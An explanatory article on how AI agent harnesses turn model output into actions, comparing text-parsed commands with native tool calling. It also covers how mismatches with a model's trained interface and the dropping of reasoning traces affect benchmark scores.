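# Text-parsed actions and native tool calling in tests of AI agents

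## How an agent's actions reach the computer

An AI agent is a language model together with a program, called the harness, that carries out actions for it. The model only produces text, so it cannot open a file, run a test or query a database by itself. The harness sends messages to the model, executes the actions the model states and returns the results. The action protocol is the set of rules by which the model states an action and the harness recognises it. Two kinds are in wide use. In a text-parsed protocol, the model writes the action in its ordinary reply and the harness extracts it by searching the text. In native tool calling, the harness first declares a set of tools to the model's interface, which returns calls as structured objects, separate from anything else the model wrote.

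In everyday use, the difference between text-parsed actions and native tool calling is mostly an implementation detail. It matters more when evaluators measure how capable a model is, because they can observe an agent only through some harness, and the developer may have trained the model to act under a different protocol from the one in the test. As Lambert says in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, a lecture on how developers train models after pretraining, "Benchmark scores are model × harness scores." How much the harness affects a score can depend on small mechanical details, starting with the form in which a model receives a conversation.

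### Messages, tokens and the loop

A harness stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that labels its origin. A system message holds standing instructions. A user message holds what the person, or the harness in the person's place, sends to the model. An assistant message holds the model's earlier output. Many interfaces add a fourth role, tool, for the results of actions.

A rule called the chat template converts this list into the single sequence of tokens that the model takes as input. Tokens are the words and word fragments that make up the model's vocabulary. The template marks the boundaries between messages with special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for structure.

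The gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, are a good example because OpenAI has published their format, harmony, in detail. Every message starts with a special token and a header that gives the role. A second special token opens the content, and a third closes the message. The header can also name a channel. A gpt-oss model writes its reasoning trace, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts, to the "analysis" channel and its reply to the user to the "final" channel.

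An agent needs little more than a list of messages and a loop. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, presents a working agent in about 60 lines of Python. The program sends the list to the model, appends the reply, finds and runs the action in it, and appends the output. It repeats these steps with the whole list until the model issues an agreed exit command. The list is the agent's record of the task, so if the harness leaves something out, the model has to do without it at the next step or find it again on the computer.

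The action protocol determines how the model learns to state an action, how the harness finds that action, and how the output gets back to the model. The Unix shell command `ls -la`, which lists the files in the current directory, including hidden ones, can illustrate all three.

### The command as ordinary text

Lieret and his co-authors also maintain mini-SWE-agent, a harness whose central class is about 100 lines long. They are part of the team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models must fix real issues from GitHub, the code-hosting site. Versions 1.x of the harness use a text-parsed protocol, and the SWE-bench team published the full class and prompt in a blog post about its GPT-5 results.

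The system message tells the agent to reply with exactly one bash code block, which is a passage between two lines of three backticks, the first labeled "bash". The block must hold one command, or several joined by shell operators, and a section headed THOUGHT should come before it. The task message repeats these rules, partly in capitals, and warns that a reply with no block or with several will fail. It also shows an incorrect reply and a correct one, in which the command is `ls -la`.

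Gulati, in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, reproduces a run in which the model began just like the sample. The task was to test the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about number sequences, by computer. The model's first reply explained that it wanted to look for existing code and then gave `ls -la` in a bash block. To the model's interface this was an assistant message like any other, a string of characters. The harness searched the string with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text:

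~~~
```bash\n(.*?)\n```
~~~

The pattern finds an opening line with the bash label and captures everything up to the next line that begins with three backticks. If there is exactly one match, the harness trims the whitespace and runs the captured text in a new subshell, so a change of directory does not carry over to the next command.

If the search returns no match, or more than one, the harness runs nothing. It adds an error text to the conversation as a user message, and the loop continues. The default text is "Please always provide EXACTLY ONE action in triple backticks." The configuration for SWE-bench has a longer version, which gives the number of actions found, shows a sample reply and refers the model to the first message for how to submit its work. The harness counts every call to the model, including those with rejected replies, towards the limits of 250 steps and $3 per task.

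The search is literal. The default prompt and error message specify triple backticks without mentioning the label, but the pattern requires it, so an unlabelled block doesn't count as an action. The SWE-bench prompt does show the label in its examples. In July 2025 callmephilip (2025), a contributor to the project, reported a less obvious problem with commands that themselves contain a bash block, which can occur when the agent writes documentation. The capture ends at the opening line of the inner block, so the harness receives a truncated command. Lieret at first defended the behaviour, arguing that the prompt gives the required format and that a model could write such a file in two steps, with a placeholder for the backticks. By November the project had made the pattern configurable and added an option that wraps commands in an XML tag instead.

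After `ls -la` runs, the harness puts the return code and output between simple tags and appends them as a user message. The task was also sent as a user message, so the model has to use the tags and context to tell a directory listing from a person's request. If the output reaches 10,000 characters, the harness keeps only the first and last 5,000 and adds advice to try a narrower command. The run ends when the first line of a command's output is the agreed phrase `COMPLETE_TASK_AND_SUBMIT_FINAL_OUTPUT`, which the model prints with `echo`.

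### The command as a tool call

Under native tool calling, the harness starts with a tool schema, a formal description of a tool's name, purpose and arguments, usually in the data notation JSON. *SWE-bench_Verified_Mini_Agentic*, from the benchmarking framework EvalScope, includes an example. It documents a 50-task version of SWE-bench with an agent loop modelled on mini-SWE-agent's. The schema declares one tool, `bash`, with a short description and two arguments. `command` is a required string, and `timeout` is an optional number of seconds that defaults to 60.

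The harness sends this schema along with the messages. If the model calls the tool, the response contains an object like the following, in the layout that OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out for its Chat Completions interface:

~~~json
{"id": "call_1",
 "type": "function",
 "function": {"name": "bash",
              "arguments": "{\"command\": \"ls -la\"}"}}
~~~

With native tool calling, the harness reads the tool's name, decodes the arguments and runs the command, without having to search prose for it. It then appends the output as a message with the role `tool`, which repeats the call's identifier. The identifier shows which call the output belongs to, since one response may hold several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will. Two commands in one reply are therefore normal with native tool calling, whereas mini-SWE-agent 1.x rejects them.

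The labels differ somewhat between interfaces. In OpenAI's newer Responses interface, the only one through which GPT-6 Astra can call tools, the harness returns the result as an item of type `function_call_output` instead of a tool-role message. With reasoning models, the harness must also pass back the reasoning items that accompanied the call.

### What happens behind the interface

In native tool calling, the model still writes out its action token by token, as it does all its output, and a program then parses the tokens. That program runs at the model provider or on the inference server (the software that runs the model), where the harness developer does not normally see it.

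The declaration becomes text as well. OpenAI inserts function definitions into the system message, in a syntax the model was trained on, and bills them as input tokens. One can follow the whole process with gpt-oss. The template rewrites the JSON schema as a TypeScript-style type declaration and places it in a message before the user's. To list the files, the model would write its reasoning to the analysis channel and then open a new message on a channel for tool calls. The header of that message would name `functions.bash` as the recipient and mark the content as JSON, and the content would be `{"command": "ls -la"}`. The model would end with a special token that signals a call, and the server would then stop generating. The server converts these tokens into the object shown above. The output goes back in a message whose header has the tool's name in place of the role and the assistant as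 the recipient.

Other models write their calls quite differently. vLLM's *Tool Calling* lists more than 20 parsers, and whoever runs vLLM, a widely used inference server, has to select one that suits the model. Some models write JSON, some a Python-style list of function calls, and some a set of XML tags. The parser for Salesforce's xLAM models accepts several styles, including JSON inside a code block, which is fairly close to what mini-SWE-agent 1.x looks for.

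Native tool calling can still produce malformed calls. In vLLM's "auto" setting, the model chooses whether to call a tool. Unless the developer marks at least one tool as strict, the server lets the model generate freely and extracts calls from the raw text, so the arguments may not fit the schema. According to vLLM's documentation, the smaller Llama models often fail to produce calls in the correct format. Strict marking makes the server constrain generation so that the arguments fit the schema, at least with parsers that support this. A well-formed call can still contain a useless command.

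Messages sent to the model must also be formatted correctly. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns companies that host the models that a mistake in mapping messages to the harmony format will at the least make function calling worse. Therefore, even when a harness uses native tool calling correctly, a faulty template can still garble the messages the model receives.

So the contrast between "text" and "structured" calls is a little misleading, because both begin as generated text. The more useful distinctions are these:

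| | mini-SWE-agent 1.x (text-parsed) | Native tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the format | Instructions and examples in the prompt | Usually the model's training, with the tool schema filling in the particulars |
| Who parses the action | The harness | The model provider or inference server |
| Several actions in one reply | An error | Allowed, if the model and settings support it |
| Label on the result | User message, like the task | Tool message or tool-output item, tied to its call |

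The difference in the first row most obviously affects test scores, though the divide is not absolute. Code blocks are common well outside agent harnesses, and Lieret and colleagues report that most models handle backticks and XML tags equally well. They describe some models, especially small or open ones, as "slightly less general" and suggest trying both.

### Why harnesses parsed text, and what replaced it

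Text protocols came first because there was little else to use. Lambert traces the pattern of today's agents to ReAct, a paper first posted in October 2022, which had a model interleave reasoning and actions in a single stream of text. Researchers had previously studied the two separately. OpenAI's models had no tool-calling interface at the time. An older edition of OpenAI's *Function calling* dates the feature to June 13, 2023, and says earlier models were not trained for it. Anyone who wanted an agent had to describe a notation in the prompt and then search the replies for it. *Build an agent from scratch*, a lesson from the teaching site DeepLearning.AI, gives a simple example. The model writes a line asking for the average weight of a Scottish terrier. The program finds that line with a regular expression and sends back the answer, and the model then writes another line asking for the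 sum of 37 and 20.

Native calling was well established by 2025, but mini-SWE-agent's developers still chose text, mainly so that the harness could work with any model. A SWE-bench blog post describes an experiment in which it took only a one-line change to make the harness pick either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 at random for each step, with both models working from the same history of plain messages. Together they solved 39 of 50 tasks, compared with 32 and 33 for the two models alone.

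A single text format also seemed to offer a fair way to compare models. SWE-bench's "bash only" leaderboard runs every model in the same minimal harness, so that readers can compare the models rather than the agents built around them. Lieret and colleagues left native calling out of their tutorial because it varies between providers, and told readers that performance should not suffer. They gave no measurements to support this, and it would take testing to find out whether it holds for models trained heavily on native calls.

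The team has since switched to tool calls in version 2.x of mini-SWE-agent, and the leaderboard now carries a warning that results from 1.x and 2.x are not necessarily comparable. The team also changed how it handles temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. It set temperature to zero in 1.x wherever a model allowed it, but no longer sets it in 2.x, so a difference in score between the two versions does not isolate the effect of switching to tool calls. *Mini SWE Agent*, the project's description of version 2, still advertises that the harness can work without the tool-calling interface.

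EvalScope's `action_protocol` option follows the same order of preference. EvalScope recommends the default, `toolcall`, for any model that supports tool calling. It describes the alternative, `backticks`, as a fallback for models without function calling. In `backticks` mode, the model must write one code block per turn with the label `mswea_bash_command`, a string unlikely to appear in a command by accident.

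## What it means for a model to be trained for an interface

EvalScope's advice depends on whether a model supports tool calling. But a model that does may still work better with the tools and message formats its developer used in training. A model's trained interface is the message format, tools and treatment of reasoning used in its agent training. An interface mismatch is a difference between the trained interface and the one a harness provides. A text-parsed protocol can create a mismatch for a model trained to act through native calls. A native harness can also create one if it declares unfamiliar tools or puts tool declarations in the wrong message.

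### The parts of a trained interface

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on a token format called harmony. According to the README in OpenAI's *gpt-oss* repository, the models will not work correctly with any other format. Harmony has analysis, final and commentary channels, and the models normally call developer-defined functions on the commentary channel.

The interface also includes a set of tools. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a browsing tool, a Python tool and "arbitrary developer functions", which are any functions a developer declares with a schema. The browsing tool has fixed function names and arguments, such as `browser.search` with a `query`. If a harness offered the same service under the name `web_lookup`, the model would have to learn the new name from the prompt.

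How a tool behaves matters too, and even OpenAI's own reference code differs slightly from the training conditions. During training, the Python tool kept its variables from one call to the next. The version in OpenAI's repository starts afresh each time, so OpenAI gave it a different description from the default one.

Where a harness declares its tools is also part of the interface. Harmony has a developer message, which ranks between the system and user messages when instructions conflict. OpenAI tells developers to declare their own functions there, and the browsing and Python tools in the system message. The model usually calls those two tools on the analysis channel, in the middle of its reasoning.

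The last part is how the harness handles reasoning. With gpt-oss, the harness passes the reasoning trace back to the model between tool calls and drops it after a final answer.

### Degrees of mismatch

No test reproduces training exactly, since at least the tasks should be new. The important questions are how far the harness departs from the trained interface and how well the model performs with those differences. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide to a closed coding model, roughly illustrates the range. OpenAI strongly recommends its exact version of `apply_patch`, a file-editing tool, because it trained the model on that tool's format for describing changes. It trained the model mainly with a terminal tool, but reports that dedicated tools for listing files or running git generally work well, and work best when their names, arguments and output stay close to those of the underlying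 command. Semantic search and other custom tools can work but need more tuning.

Some of the advice concerns small formatting details. OpenAI saw better performance when the shell tool took its command as a single string instead of a list. When the model makes several calls at once, OpenAI suggests placing all the calls before all the results to keep the history "more in-distribution", or closer to what the model saw in training. It recommends removing the middle of long tool output for the same reason. It gives no scores for these choices, and each one alone seems unlikely to matter much.

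OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* reports a 2% increase in the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked SWE-bench tasks, when OpenAI declared tools through the interface instead of pasting their schemas into the system prompt. GPT-4.1, an older model, had more training than its predecessors on tools declared this way. The result suggests that a mismatch between a model's training and its interface can have a small but measurable effect.

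A mismatch depends on both the model and the harness, unlike other causes of a low score. Even a well-designed tool can be a mismatch for a model that learned to use a clumsier one. A badly worded prompt, by contrast, omits or misstates something any model would need, such as where to save the answer, and one can fix it without knowing how the model was trained. A poorly chosen tool, such as a file viewer that shows only the first page, would hinder any agent that had to rely on it. A model that lacks a capability fails even under the interface it was trained to use.

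In practice, it can be hard to tell a prompting error from a mismatch between model and interface, or from a fault in the harness. OpenAI (2025) told users of GPT-5-Codex, an earlier coding model, not to ask for preambles, the short messages in which an agent announces what it is about to do. The model did not support them, and asking for one made it stop before finishing the task. This seems better described as a mismatch than as a prompting error, because the request is clear and would be harmless with many other models. GPT-5.3-Codex can write preambles, but its harness must send back a `phase` label with each assistant message to distinguish progress notes from final answers. OpenAI warns of significant degradation if the label is lost, and an evaluator could easily blame the prompt for a failure that the harness caused by losing it.

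### The gpt-oss study

*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to reconstruct a trained interface from outside. OpenAI had published a score of 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified, but the model scored 26% on the SWE-bench leaderboard. OpenAI had also published a score of 60.7% for gpt-oss-20b, and Mavrin knew of no independent reproduction of it.

In the leaderboard's public logs, gpt-oss-120b called `apply_patch` 860 times, although the harness had not defined such a tool. `apply_patch` is a real tool from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Mavrin concluded that the model had learned in training to edit files this way and kept doing so whether or not the tool was available. When Mavrin supplied the Codex version, the problem disappeared.

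That suggested looking for other trained tools by giving the model no tool definitions and seeing what it tried to call. Mavrin took 5,683 examples of reasoning and tool use from agent logs and fed 651 of the reasoning passages to the model. Most produced no call to a recognisable tool. The most frequent calls were to `container.exec`, which runs shell commands (4.8%), `repo_browser.print_tree`, which lists directories (3.4%), and `repo_browser.apply_patch` (1.2%). Further rounds of sampling showed which arguments each tool takes.

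Mavrin also asked the model directly which `repo_browser` tools exist. In 160 replies it named more than 170, most of them in under 2% of replies. To separate real tools from inventions, Mavrin compared these answers with the calls the model had made in 1,201 samples without definitions:

| Tool | Share of replies that named it | Calls without a definition | Mavrin's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print_tree` | 28.1% | 101 | Confirmed |
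| `search` | 34.4% | 11 | Confirmed |
| `open_file` | 44.4% | 3 | Confirmed |
| `apply_patch` | 2.5% | 8 | Confirmed |
| `read_file` | 25.0% | 1 | Probably another name for `open_file` |
| `delete_file` | 8.8% | 0 | Invented |
| `write_file` | 7.5% | 0 | Invented |

The model's own account was unreliable. It named `delete_file` more often than `apply_patch`, which it actually used. The evidence is strong for `print_tree` but weak for `open_file`, which has only three calls. The distinction between `open_file` and `read_file` is based on a difference of two calls.

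Defining the tools made the model use them far more. Calls to `print_tree` rose from 29.4% to 98.6% of samples with a prompt that invited exploration, calls to `search` from 3.8% to 58.8% on search prompts, and calls to `open_file` from 1.2% to 21.2% on prompts about reading code. `open_file` calls reached 60% when the prompt gave both a file path and line numbers. Defining any tool can be expected to increase its use somewhat, so the rise does not by itself show that the model learned these tools in training. The calls it made without definitions are better evidence of that.

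The placement of the tool definitions also mattered. Mavrin first put them in the developer message, following OpenAI's instructions for ordinary functions, but the model didn't call the tools reliably until the definitions were moved to the system message. This fits OpenAI's rule for the browsing and Python tools, and suggests that OpenAI had treated the recovered tools as built-in ones during training. Mavrin gives no call rates for the developer message, so the size of the effect is unknown.

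### A native harness and its scores

Mavrin then used these findings to build a harness, starting from mini-SWE-agent. Most inference servers accept messages in the Chat Completions layout and convert them to harmony. Mavrin's harness does the conversion itself with OpenAI's harmony library, sends tokens to the model and decodes the tokens that come back. Each run starts with a system message with the reasoning level and tools, a developer message with instructions, and a user message with the task. A message on the final channel ends the run. If the model produces a malformed call, the harness lets it retry up to ten times.

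The resulting scores for gpt-oss-20b were very close to OpenAI's:

| Benchmark and reasoning level | OpenAI | Mavrin | Mavrin's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2–64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3–57.7% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) with tools, medium | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5–95.0% |

The intervals are too wide to rule out a difference of a few points. The SWE-bench tasks also differed slightly, since Mavrin ran all 500 and OpenAI states that it used a fixed subset of 477 that it had validated on its own systems. This can't have changed much, because including the other 23 tasks would have left OpenAI's high-reasoning score between about 58% and 62.5%.

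At high reasoning, long reasoning traces often overflowed the model's context window, and Mavrin restarted those runs until the agent reached a final message. Tasks that would otherwise have ended without an answer therefore got more than the single attempt implied by "pass@1". The paper does not report how many tasks benefited, and the model card does not explain how OpenAI handled overflows. Mavrin describes the restarts only for high reasoning, so the medium result is the cleaner reproduction.

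It is therefore reasonable to believe that the published scores for gpt-oss-20b are real and that an outsider can obtain them with the public weights. Mavrin also calls the 36-point gap for gpt-oss-120b "the expected cost of harness mismatch", but the experiments support this claim much less well.

The gap was measured with gpt-oss-120b, but the reproduction used gpt-oss-20b. Mavrin did not run the larger model in the new harness or the smaller one in an ordinary harness. The paper assumes that gpt-oss-20b would score no higher than 26% on the leaderboard. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because OpenAI's table puts the smaller model slightly ahead at medium reasoning, by 53.2% to 52.6%.

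There is some independent evidence that gpt-oss-20b does badly in mini-SWE-agent. *ReCUBE* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use the rest of a code repository when they write code, reports about 25 format errors per task for this model. The model also never called any of the extra tools that the benchmark supplied in one condition. *ReCUBE* attributes these problems to the harmony format, calls the model "fundamentally incompatible" with the harness and leaves it out of the main agent comparison. Incompatibility is surely too strong a claim about harmony models in general, since gpt-oss-120b uses the same format and scored 26% on the SWE-bench leaderboard. Still, such a high error rate makes Mavrin's assumption about the smaller model easier to accept.

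The harness may also not account for all 36 points, because the two scores may come from runs with different settings. OpenAI's 62.4% is for high reasoning, and Mavrin does not give the reasoning level of the leaderboard run. If it was medium, the gpt-oss default, the matching published score is 52.6% and the gap shrinks to about 27 points. Even OpenAI's score at low reasoning, 47.9%, is well above 26%, so a large gap remains whichever level was used. The sampling temperature may also have differed, since OpenAI recommends 1 for gpt-oss and mini-SWE-agent 1.x used zero where it could.

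Finally, Mavrin changed the tools and the message format together. An ablation, which changes one component at a time, would have needed two more runs, one with the recovered tools through Chat Completions and one with only a shell through native harmony. Without those runs, the 860 calls to `apply_patch` are suggestive but do not show how many tasks failed because the tool was missing, particularly as a model can recover from a rejected call and edit the file another way.

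The format could have hurt performance in more than one way. *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user report on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, describes several departures from the harmony specification in the template distributed with gpt-oss-120b, mostly in tool calling. If such errors affected the leaderboard run, correcting the template might have recovered part of the loss without a native harness. I suspect both the tools and the format mattered, but we can't tell from the paper how much of the gap each caused.

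The gap for gpt-oss-120b also looks unusually large. Mavrin argues that any model trained on specific tools and a specific format might underperform in a generic harness, and cites Devstral Small 2, which scores 68% in its developer's harness and 56.4% on the leaderboard. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent harnesses, lists similar gaps for two Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% in the developer's harness, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 64.9% and 72.7%. These differences of 8 to 12 points are large enough to reorder a leaderboard, but they are only about a third of the gap for gpt-oss-120b. Both Claude models also came within half a point of the developer's figure in SWE-agent, an open harness with editing tools as well as a shell, so an outside harness can do almost as well as the developer's own. These scores don't show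 whether the editing tools helped because Claude had been trained to use them or because they were good tools.

### Training across many harnesses

If narrow training causes mismatch, a developer can try to prevent it by training a model in many different harnesses. MiniMax (2026), a Chinese AI company, describes doing this in its report on the M2 models. Its system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards, puts a gateway between the model and the harness. Any harness can send requests to the gateway without exposing how it manages its context or tools. The system records the model's inputs and outputs and trains on those pairs. MiniMax says it has validated this design across "hundreds of distinct agent scaffolds and thousands of tool invocation formats" ("scaffold" is another word for harness).

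The company also varied its training data. For web research tasks, it changed the harness from run to run so that the model would not depend on one layout of tools, and it sampled each finance and spreadsheet task under several harnesses. The rewards included a penalty for format errors in tool calls. A model trained this way should learn to read and follow the tool definitions it is given, whereas a model trained with a single harness could memorise one set.

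This is a good reason not to assume that every model would behave like gpt-oss. However, the claim about hundreds of harnesses is only that the training system can work with them, and the finished model may not score equally well in all of them. The direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one in a single harness and one in many, and compare both in harnesses that neither was trained in.

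A model trained on varied tools may also still tend to call particular ones. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on arbitrary developer functions, but the model still called `apply_patch` where no such tool existed. A developer can also vary one part of the interface while keeping another fixed. MiniMax's fine-tuning data always has the model reason between actions, so a harness that prevented this could be a mismatch even if its tool format were familiar.

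### What outsiders can learn about closed models

Mavrin's method relied on open weights. With a closed model, an evaluator can't see the formatted messages or the raw reply. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the old completions endpoint, which took a plain text prompt, as unsupported. An evaluator can still observe which commands and argument names a closed model tends to use, but must rely on what the developer discloses for most of the trained interface.

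Anthropic discloses some of the tools it trained Claude to use. Its *How tool use works* describes the schemas it publishes for memory, bash, text editing, and computer and browser control as "trained-in". The company says it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with these exact schemas, and that Claude therefore calls them more reliably and recovers from errors better than with a custom tool that does the same job. It also tells developers that if they are writing a regular expression to extract a decision from the model's output, which is roughly what a text-parsed harness does, they should have used a tool call. Anthropic does not say how much less reliable Claude is with a custom tool or a text protocol.

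OpenAI's most informative document of this kind is the GPT-5.3-Codex guide, which also recommends the open-source code of the Codex command-line agent as the best reference implementation. For newer models, the evidence is more indirect. OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, whose examples use GPT-6 Astra, tells developers not to supply an input schema for the tool because the model can already construct the operations. This strongly suggests that the model was trained on the tool, although the server might also add a description that developers don't see. OpenAI also lists ten supported tools for GPT-6 Astra, from web search to computer use, but this is weaker evidence because a model can support a tool through general skill at reading schemas.

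These documents advise customers, and the developers who write them have a commercial interest in the use of their own tools. They are still the best available evidence of what a closed model was trained on, and a developer has little to gain from recommending a tool that makes its model perform worse. They omit most of what an evaluator would need to predict the size of a mismatch, such as how many other harnesses the developer used and how much the model's score drops in a harness other than the recommended one.

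The information also goes out of date with each new model. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* lists one version for Claude Sonnet 3.5, another for Sonnet 3.7 and a third, which drops the undo command, for the Claude 4 models. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* notes that from GPT-6.2 onward, the Responses interface places top-level instructions after the input. If a harness uses top-level instructions, an evaluator who moves it unchanged from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra will therefore send the new model its messages in a different order.

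## How a harness can discard or disable a model's reasoning

A harness can execute every command correctly and still leave a model with less reasoning to work from than it had in training. This happens because of the settings the harness sends with each request and what it passes back after each step. These aren't strictly part of the action protocol, but several developers' rules for keeping reasoning depend on native tool calls. A harness that parses actions from text can therefore fall outside those rules, often without any error message.

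### Off, dropped and retained

During an agent task, a model's reasoning can be off, dropped or retained. If it is off, the model goes straight from the latest output to its next action. If it is dropped, the model writes a reasoning trace before each action but no longer has that trace at the next step. If it is retained, the model reads its earlier traces along with its earlier actions and their results.

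MiniMax writes the difference between the last two as an update to the history H that the model reads. At step t the model produces a trace r and an action a, and the computer returns an observation o:

~~~
Retained:  H(t+1) = H(t) + r(t) + a(t) + o(t)
Dropped:   H(t+1) = H(t) + a(t) + o(t)
~~~

With reasoning off, the history also follows the second line, since there is no trace to store. But the model in the dropped condition still reasons before every action, so a test that switches reasoning off measures something different from one that strips old traces, and a harness can do either without the other.

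Old reasoning traces are useful because they contain the model's conclusions. Suppose an agent looking for a bug opens a parser file, decides that the parser is correct, and suspects the code that calls it. If the harness discards the trace, the history still contains the command and the file's contents, but not the model's conclusions. The model has to work them out again, and it may reopen the file.

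Text-parsed protocols sometimes preserve some of the model's reasoning when the harness discards the separate reasoning trace. For example, mini-SWE-agent 1.x asks for a THOUGHT section in every reply, which stays in the history because it is ordinary reply text. This helps less when the section is short, and a model trained to reason in the separate trace may write only a sentence or two there.

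### How a user message deletes the trace

The clearest published rule comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases the weights of its models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1, discarded its reasoning as soon as a second round of messages arrived. In a task with tools, this made the model reason through the whole problem again for every call, which wasted tokens. For V3.2 the company changed the rule, which now works like this:

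1. The harness sends the task as a user message. The model writes a trace and calls a tool.
2. The harness returns the output as a tool message. The trace stays in the context, and the model continues from it.
3. The same happens after every further call, as long as only tool messages arrive.
4. When a new user message arrives, the rule deletes all the earlier traces. The tool calls and their results stay.

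This makes sense in a chat, where a new user message often brings a new question. However, some harnesses report the output of each command in a user message, which triggers the deletion in step 4 after every command.

If a model writes 500 tokens of reasoning per step in a 40-step task, it has written 39 traces by step 40. It can read all 39 × 500 = 19,500 tokens of that reasoning if the harness uses tool messages, but none of it if the harness uses user messages. The evaluator pays for those tokens either way, and may pay for more with user messages because the model may have to repeat its reasoning. Keeping the traces would fill about 15% of the 128,000-token context window that DeepSeek used in its tests.

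DeepSeek names Roo Code (a coding agent) and Terminus as harnesses that return results in user messages. mini-SWE-agent 1.x does the same, so the rule should delete V3.2's reasoning traces there too.

### Terminus and the advice to switch reasoning off

Terminus is part of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out in a computer terminal. Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) describes the first version as a "neutral test bed" for comparing models. Its developers argued that existing agents were poorly suited to this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked only with Anthropic's models, and other companies might have built their agents around the strengths and limits of their own models. Terminus works with almost any model. Its only tool is a terminal session that stays open between commands, which the model operates by sending keystrokes. The harness runs outside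 the task's container and connects to the session remotely, so it keeps working when the software inside the container is broken.

The current version, Terminus 2, has a variant in which the model writes its output in XML. This variant and DeepSeek's description of Terminus suggest that an exchange goes roughly as follows. The model gets the task in a user message and replies in text. The harness extracts the keystrokes from the reply, types them into the terminal and sends what the terminal shows as the next user message. The design is neutral in that every model gets the same kind of messages, but one model can keep all its earlier reasoning while another keeps none, depending on the rule each developer chose.

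DeepSeek therefore recommended non-thinking models for such harnesses ("thinking" is the company's word for reasoning before a reply). A model whose traces are discarded at every step loses much of the benefit of V3.2's rule but still has to generate the tokens. This is a sensible argument about efficiency, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* does not report the model's score in Terminus with thinking on. A model that reasons afresh at each step may well do better than one that does not reason, even if it does worse than one that keeps its traces.

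MiniMax, by contrast, ran its M2.7 model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the XML version of Terminus 2 with thinking on, and says that its models carried their reasoning forward from step to step. M2.7 scored 57.0%. MiniMax does not explain how the reasoning was kept in this kind of harness, but the result suggests that Terminus does not by itself rule out reasoning, and that the problem DeepSeek describes comes from combining a model's rule with a harness.

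DeepSeek has since revised its rule. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), deleting traces at each user message still wasted tokens on long jobs, because the model had to rebuild its understanding of the problem each time. The V4 models can read a million tokens, which leaves room for more traces, so DeepSeek now keeps all of them in conversations with tool calls. It still deletes them at each user message in ordinary chat.

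DeepSeek warns that this may not solve the problem with Terminus. User messages no longer delete traces during tool use, but a harness that simulates tools through user messages may not trigger the rule for tool-calling conversations. The software that prepares the model's input can treat a Terminus run as a long chat in which a person keeps pasting in terminal output, and it still deletes traces in chats. DeepSeek continues to recommend its non-thinking mode for such harnesses, so an evaluator who replaces V3.2 with V4 in Terminus should not assume that V4 will keep its traces.

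### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask harnesses to send back

OpenAI and Anthropic do not give customers the raw reasoning traces of their closed models, so to carry the reasoning into the next request, a harness has to store an encrypted object and send it back. In Anthropic's interface, this object is a thinking block. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that each block carries a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full trace, and that the server decrypts it to rebuild the model's input. On most newer Claude models, the readable part of the block is empty by default, so a harness that saved only blocks with text would discard the reasoning.

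The companies' rules have changed in the same direction as DeepSeek's:

| Developer | Older rule | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3.2 keeps traces through tool results and deletes them at a user message | V4 keeps all traces in tool-calling conversations, but not in ordinary chat |
| OpenAI | With a function result, return all reasoning since the last user message; the model does not see older reasoning | Return every output item; some models can also read the reasoning from earlier turns |
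| Anthropic | Return the thinking block with each tool result; the server strips thinking from earlier turns | Return all earlier thinking blocks unchanged with each request |

OpenAI used to let developers discard older reasoning items, except when answering a function call, according to documentation quoted by a user in *Responses API Context Management*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. According to a guide the user also quotes, the model would not see reasoning from an older turn even if the developer sent it. OpenAI now tells developers who manage the history themselves to preserve every item in the response. Reasoning items arrive encrypted by default, and on models that support it, the setting `reasoning.context: "all_turns"` adds the available reasoning from earlier turns to the model's next input. OpenAI also asks developers to preserve the history that produced the reasoning,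 which could matter for a harness that edits or shortens old messages.

In August 2025, Anthropic required developers to include the complete thinking block when they sent a tool result. It automatically stripped thinking from earlier turns once a new user turn began outside the tool cycle. Anthropic now ties thinking blocks to the conversation so far and requires developers to return them unchanged with each follow-up request.

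Under the older rules, all three companies' models would have lost their traces in a text-parsed harness, because each command's output came back as an ordinary user message, which marked the start of a new turn. The rule for gpt-oss, which keeps traces between tool calls and drops them after a final answer, probably has the same effect. A reply with a bash block is not a tool call, so the software would most likely treat it as a final answer and remove the reasoning behind it. This may explain part of the gap Mavrin found between OpenAI's score for gpt-oss-120b and the one on the SWE-bench leaderboard, alongside the missing tools and the altered message format.

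An evaluator who wants to know whether a harness preserves reasoning has to look at the type of content in a message as well as the message's role. In the worked example in Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, the harness returns a weather report to Claude in a message with the role "user". The report is in a `tool_result` block that carries the identifier of the call, and Anthropic treats the whole sequence of calls and results as a single assistant turn. Sending the same report as plain text in a message with the same role would start a new turn.

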